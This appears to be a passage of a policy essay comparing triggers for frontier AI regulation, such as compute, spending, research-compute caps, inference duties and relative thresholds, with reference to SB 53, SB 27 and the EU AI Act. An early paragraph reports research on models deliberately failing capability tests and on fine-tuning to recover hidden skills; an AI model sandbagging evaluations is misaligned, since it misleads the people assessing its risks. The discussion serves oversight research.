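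The United States and China already expect to exchange methods for testing models before release. A joint body with testers from both countries could go further and reduce several of these faults.

Elicitation would probably improve most, because testers from a rival government would try hard to find a forbidden skill, while the developer's own government may not. Both teams could first test the same models and compare results, much as American and Soviet scientists measured the same two nuclear explosions in 1988. They would then know how much of any later disagreement came from their methods. A joint body could also pay for hundreds of secret tasks, regularly write new ones, and keep a few old models so that it could adjust the limit whenever a new test changed the scale.

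Fine-tuning could also make it harder for a model to fail tests deliberately. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore a skill that researchers had trained a model to hide. Testers who could do this would have a much better idea of what a model can do. But they would need deep access to the model, and a company would worry that a rival's inspectors might steal the parameters.

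Confidentiality is already a problem among American organisations. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Chinese inspectors would face stricter limits, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence. The body could let inspectors from both sides view the evidence in a secure room and report only the result, but the inspectors would still take home what they had learned.

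Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its network of independent evaluators, which would at least produce more people able to do this work. But no testing body could test a model before it was trained, test for a danger nobody had thought of, or test a model that a government kept secret. To find a secret model, inspectors would have to look for the chips and data centres used to train it.

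## Which other measurable triggers have been proposed?

Capability tests come too late for a developer to know whether a law will apply, so researchers and legislators have proposed measuring other things, such as a company's spending, its number of customers, or the share of its chips that it uses for research. California's SB 53 contains a useful list of criteria for judging these measures.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the list, which guides the state's yearly review of the law's definitions. A definition should be simple, developers should be able to apply it before training or deploying a model, and outsiders should be able to verify it. The definitions must also match any federal one that fits the purposes of California's law. The California Department of Technology stopped taking public comments for its first recommendations at the start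 of June.

The definitions are also supposed to reflect technological developments, but the list doesn't include how closely a measure follows capability. The table adds that question, and its answers are rough judgments.

| Trigger | Known in advance? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | Yes | Mostly, apart from disputes over what counts | Partly, from cloud records | Roughly, and less well each year |
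| Training compute relative to the largest model | Yes, if officials publish the figure first | Less so, because someone must know the largest total | Partly | It finds the frontier, not a level of capability |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Weakly |
| Developer's spending on AI research | Mostly | Fairly, once the law defines AI research | Mostly, from audited accounts | Roughly, for the company as a whole |
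| Share of compute used for AI research | Yes, because the company decides it | No | Only with auditors inside the company | No, it affects the speed of progress |
| Compute used to run models | Partly | No | Partly, through cloud companies | Partly |
| Number of users | No | Yes | Partly | No, it measures reach |
| Lower compute threshold for biological data | Yes | Fairly | Partly | Roughly, for one kind of danger |

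### Rules keyed to the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on general-purpose models counts, and the dollar amount is just an illustration.

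They compare AI to banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because its products change quickly and an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some dangers in AI also come from the company more than from any one model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or a developer might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would cross a compute threshold alone.

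A rule of this kind also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any important new capabilities in its models, however it divides them up. After the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had taken more than 10^26 operations. That wouldn't have mattered under a spending test, although the attack would still have had to fit the law's list of incidents.

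Ball and Ramakrishnan consider whether a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a spending threshold. They reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. SB 53's revenue test already includes affiliates' revenue.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well below $1 billion. They reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules because their models would pose new or greater risks. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in making power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack.

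Spending is probably a better measure than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. A revenue test would have exempted it no matter how large a model it trained, but a spending test would cover it once it spent the money fast enough.

But a spending test needs accounting rules. If safety research counts towards the $1 billion, a company just below the line has a reason to do less of it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such rules, to avoid discouraging responsible precautions and to help companies and governments count in the same way. A fixed sum also buys more compute as chip prices fall. Ball and Ramakrishnan still expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more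 slowly than their models do.

### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a more ambitious plan in November 2026. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would first have to show where their compute goes, through what the plan calls verified compute allocation disclosures:

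1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip, and for how many hours.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and estimates how much of its capacity sat idle.
3. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
4. An independent auditor checks the totals, and the company publishes them.

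In the plan's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. Most of the rest goes to filters against misuse or sits idle. A cap would shift compute from capabilities research to the other uses.

Separating capabilities research, which is capped, from safety research is a weak point, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research. They admit there are many edge cases, but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as nothing outside the capped category improves capabilities much.

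They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, by a year. Data from Epoch AI allow a simple check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, and that OpenAI split it about evenly between research and serving users. A cut from 50% to 15% divides research compute by 3.3. If the total keeps quadrupling every year, growth makes up for the cut after

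12 × log(3.3) / log(4) ≈ 10 months.

Starting from the 64% in the plan's example, it takes about 13 months. A capped company's research compute would therefore stay 10 to 13 months behind where it would be without the cap, which fits the estimate of a year. If computing power only doubled each year, the delay would be twice as long. The calculation leaves out everything else that research depends on, including the researchers' skill and how much AI systems help them.

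A share also only weakly limits the size of any one model. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Fifteen percent of that, about 260,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in 11 days at 40% of peak speed. A company can also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why the group prefers a cap on research compute to a limit on training runs alone. If researchers can keep experimenting while large runs are on hold, they will develop better methods that go unused. Capability might then jump when training resumes, or another country might steal the methods in the meantime. A cap on research compute covers experiments, which compute thresholds leave out. Lifland distinguishes a cap that always applies from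 one that applies only when a company fails a risk assessment or its models reach a certain capability. A conditional cap would bring back the difficulties of measuring capability.

Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan, and a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

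A version of the idea is already before California's legislature in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7. The bill would require monthly, independently verified reports on how developers divide their compute, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that from April 2027 it would also cap the share used for frontier research and make developers wait before using a new model to automate that research. They strongly support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz also supports it, but expects good objections to its main provisions and reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, worries about fractional caps.

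### Obligations on running models

Existing compute thresholds apply to training, although a model can do more when it has longer to reason. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses hypothetical figures to suggest that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning.

A threshold on total inference compute would mostly measure a model's popularity. Suppose a company serves a trillion tokens a day from a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The company would pass 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half months without the model becoming any more capable.

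Ansari instead looks at duties that apply while a model is running, such as monitoring, verification and blocking misuse. For instance, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who run models on a very large scale. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari examines, 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. This count makes inference rules look more practical than they are, because it shows only that the technology exists. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models.

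Privacy is another objection. A developer performs only a few large training runs, but its customers send enormous numbers of requests, and a regulator who monitored those requests would learn a great deal about ordinary people. Rules for cloud companies would also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Ansari treats training thresholds as a first screen, with inference rules added on top. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies works partly in this way, since it depends on a data centre's total processing performance and so applies whether the customer is training a model or running one.

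### Users and the other criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether a model below 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
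- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

User numbers are easy to understand but are a weak indicator of capability. They are also unknown before release and don't account for a powerful model that a company uses only internally. But a widely used model can do harm without being especially capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on. Someone who manipulated it could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon.

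The main objection to Annex XIII as a whole is that developers can't predict how officials will weigh its seven criteria. The 10^25 threshold partly solves this problem by giving most developers a clear rule, and the Commission can reserve its discretion for unusual cases. That discretion would be useful for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was below the threshold but had many users.

### Lower thresholds for biology

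President Biden set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general threshold. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a general threshold at or above that level would have covered none of them.

Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so C = 6ND gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 22 times the executive order's lower threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's. Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but the compute total would have been the same if they had included them.

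The word "mainly" creates another gap. Training a general model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 1% of it on biological sequences, would use 9 × 10^23 FLOP on biology and trigger neither of the order's thresholds. Drafters could close this gap by counting the compute used on biological data, whatever its share of the total.

A more serious objection is that the rule would cover many university laboratories, since the computing for a 10^23 run costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. A light duty, such as telling the government what kinds of sequences the data contains, would be reasonable at that level, but a licence probably wouldn't be.

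### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold covers any model trained with at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used for the largest model so far. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) describe a version in which officials would set the threshold at the start of each quarter, based on the largest training run to date. Developers would then know the threshold before starting a run.

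Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their forecasts for fixed thresholds count all models up to the end of the year, while those for the relative threshold count only that year's new models. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
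| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Within tenfold of the largest model | 15 in the year (6 to 29) | 15 in the year (7 to 35) |

A regulator with a fixed staff would find the relative threshold much easier to manage. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts similar growth for a fixed threshold, with 10 to 80 models above 10^26 by 2027, depending on investment.

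Nobody outside the companies has a full count to compare with these forecasts. Epoch AI's public list has 33 models above 10^25 and 22 more that might be, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning had forecast 32 to 64 by the end of that year, so the count was on track. They had also forecast 3 to 11 models above 10^26 by then, but the list has only two with estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Later evidence also suggests a count near the low end. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is below 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also below that threshold. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 therefore looks somewhat high, though it could still be right if enough undisclosed totals exceed the threshold.

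The case against relative thresholds is that a dangerous model doesn't become safer because someone else trains a larger one. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, a relative threshold rises about 17-fold in two years. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls eightfold over the same period. A developer could then match a model that was just at the original threshold using about 1/130 of the compute that the new threshold requires. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier.

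California's instructions favour a relative threshold, because the department has to keep the definition of a frontier model on models "at the frontier". This makes sense for a law that aims to give officials early sight of new capabilities, but much less for a law against a specific danger, such as help with making pathogens. Drafters could also combine the two, with a relative threshold for the heaviest duties and a fixed one for basic reporting.

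### Who changes the number, and how fast?

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the original law gave it. The European Parliament and the member governments can then block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time, but they can't rewrite it. This process is fast by legislative standards, though it still depends on the Commission deciding to act.

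California's process is slower because the Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally become binding in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 2.8 over that year. SB 1047 would have been quicker because it allowed yearly updates by regulation, which needed only a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary.

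SB 27 would allow even faster changes, with California's Office of Emergency Services adjusting the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The office would face intense lobbying every three months because it would have so much influence over some of the world's most valuable companies.

An automatic schedule avoids both delay and lobbying, and American merger law shows that it can work. Companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size, and that threshold rises each year with the size of the economy. It went from $50 million in 2000 to $126.4 million in 2025 without a new vote in Congress. But while officials can look up the size of the economy, no agency publishes a figure for algorithmic progress. A relative threshold is easier to automate because officials only have to know the largest training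 total, but it rises over time, when guarding against a fixed danger requires lowering it.

A schedule could also serve as a default. For example, the threshold might halve every year unless officials gave public reasons for a different number. Officials could still correct a bad forecast, but the threshold would no longer stay the same if they did nothing.

### Combining triggers

Some laws require a developer to meet two tests, and others apply if it meets either one. SB 27's research cap would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 FLOP. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, listed six measures of size: market value, capital raised, research spending, revenue, training compute and staff. It also required the company to have AI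 systems with frontier capabilities. Market value and capital raised would help identify companies such as Safe Superintelligence.

Two cases show how much the combination matters. The first is GPT-4.5, which took an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and came from OpenAI, whose revenue and research spending are far above every proposed limit. Suppose OpenAI had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The second is a hypothetical start-up with $20 million in revenue that spends $300 million on research and trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both companies sell in Europe, and the model trained with the most compute in the world is Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

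| Rule | GPT-4.5 | The start-up's model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Not covered | Lighter duties only |
| SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25 | All duties | Lighter duties only |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| Within tenfold of the largest model | Covered | Covered |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 27: spending above $1 billion and a model above 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |
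| Spending above $1 billion and a model above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spending above $1 billion or a model above 10^26 | Covered | Covered |

Requiring a company to meet both tests suits a heavy obligation such as a research cap, because it exempts small companies and companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models. The compute threshold should then be low, as it is in SB 27, or the law will miss efficient laboratories. For reporting duties, it makes more sense to apply the law when a company meets either test, since covering a harmless company places little burden on it.

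Neither combination covers a small developer with a very efficient model. A start-up that spent $100 million on research and used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matched today's best would fall outside every rule in the table. In Europe, the Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII. California has no such power, but SB 53's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.
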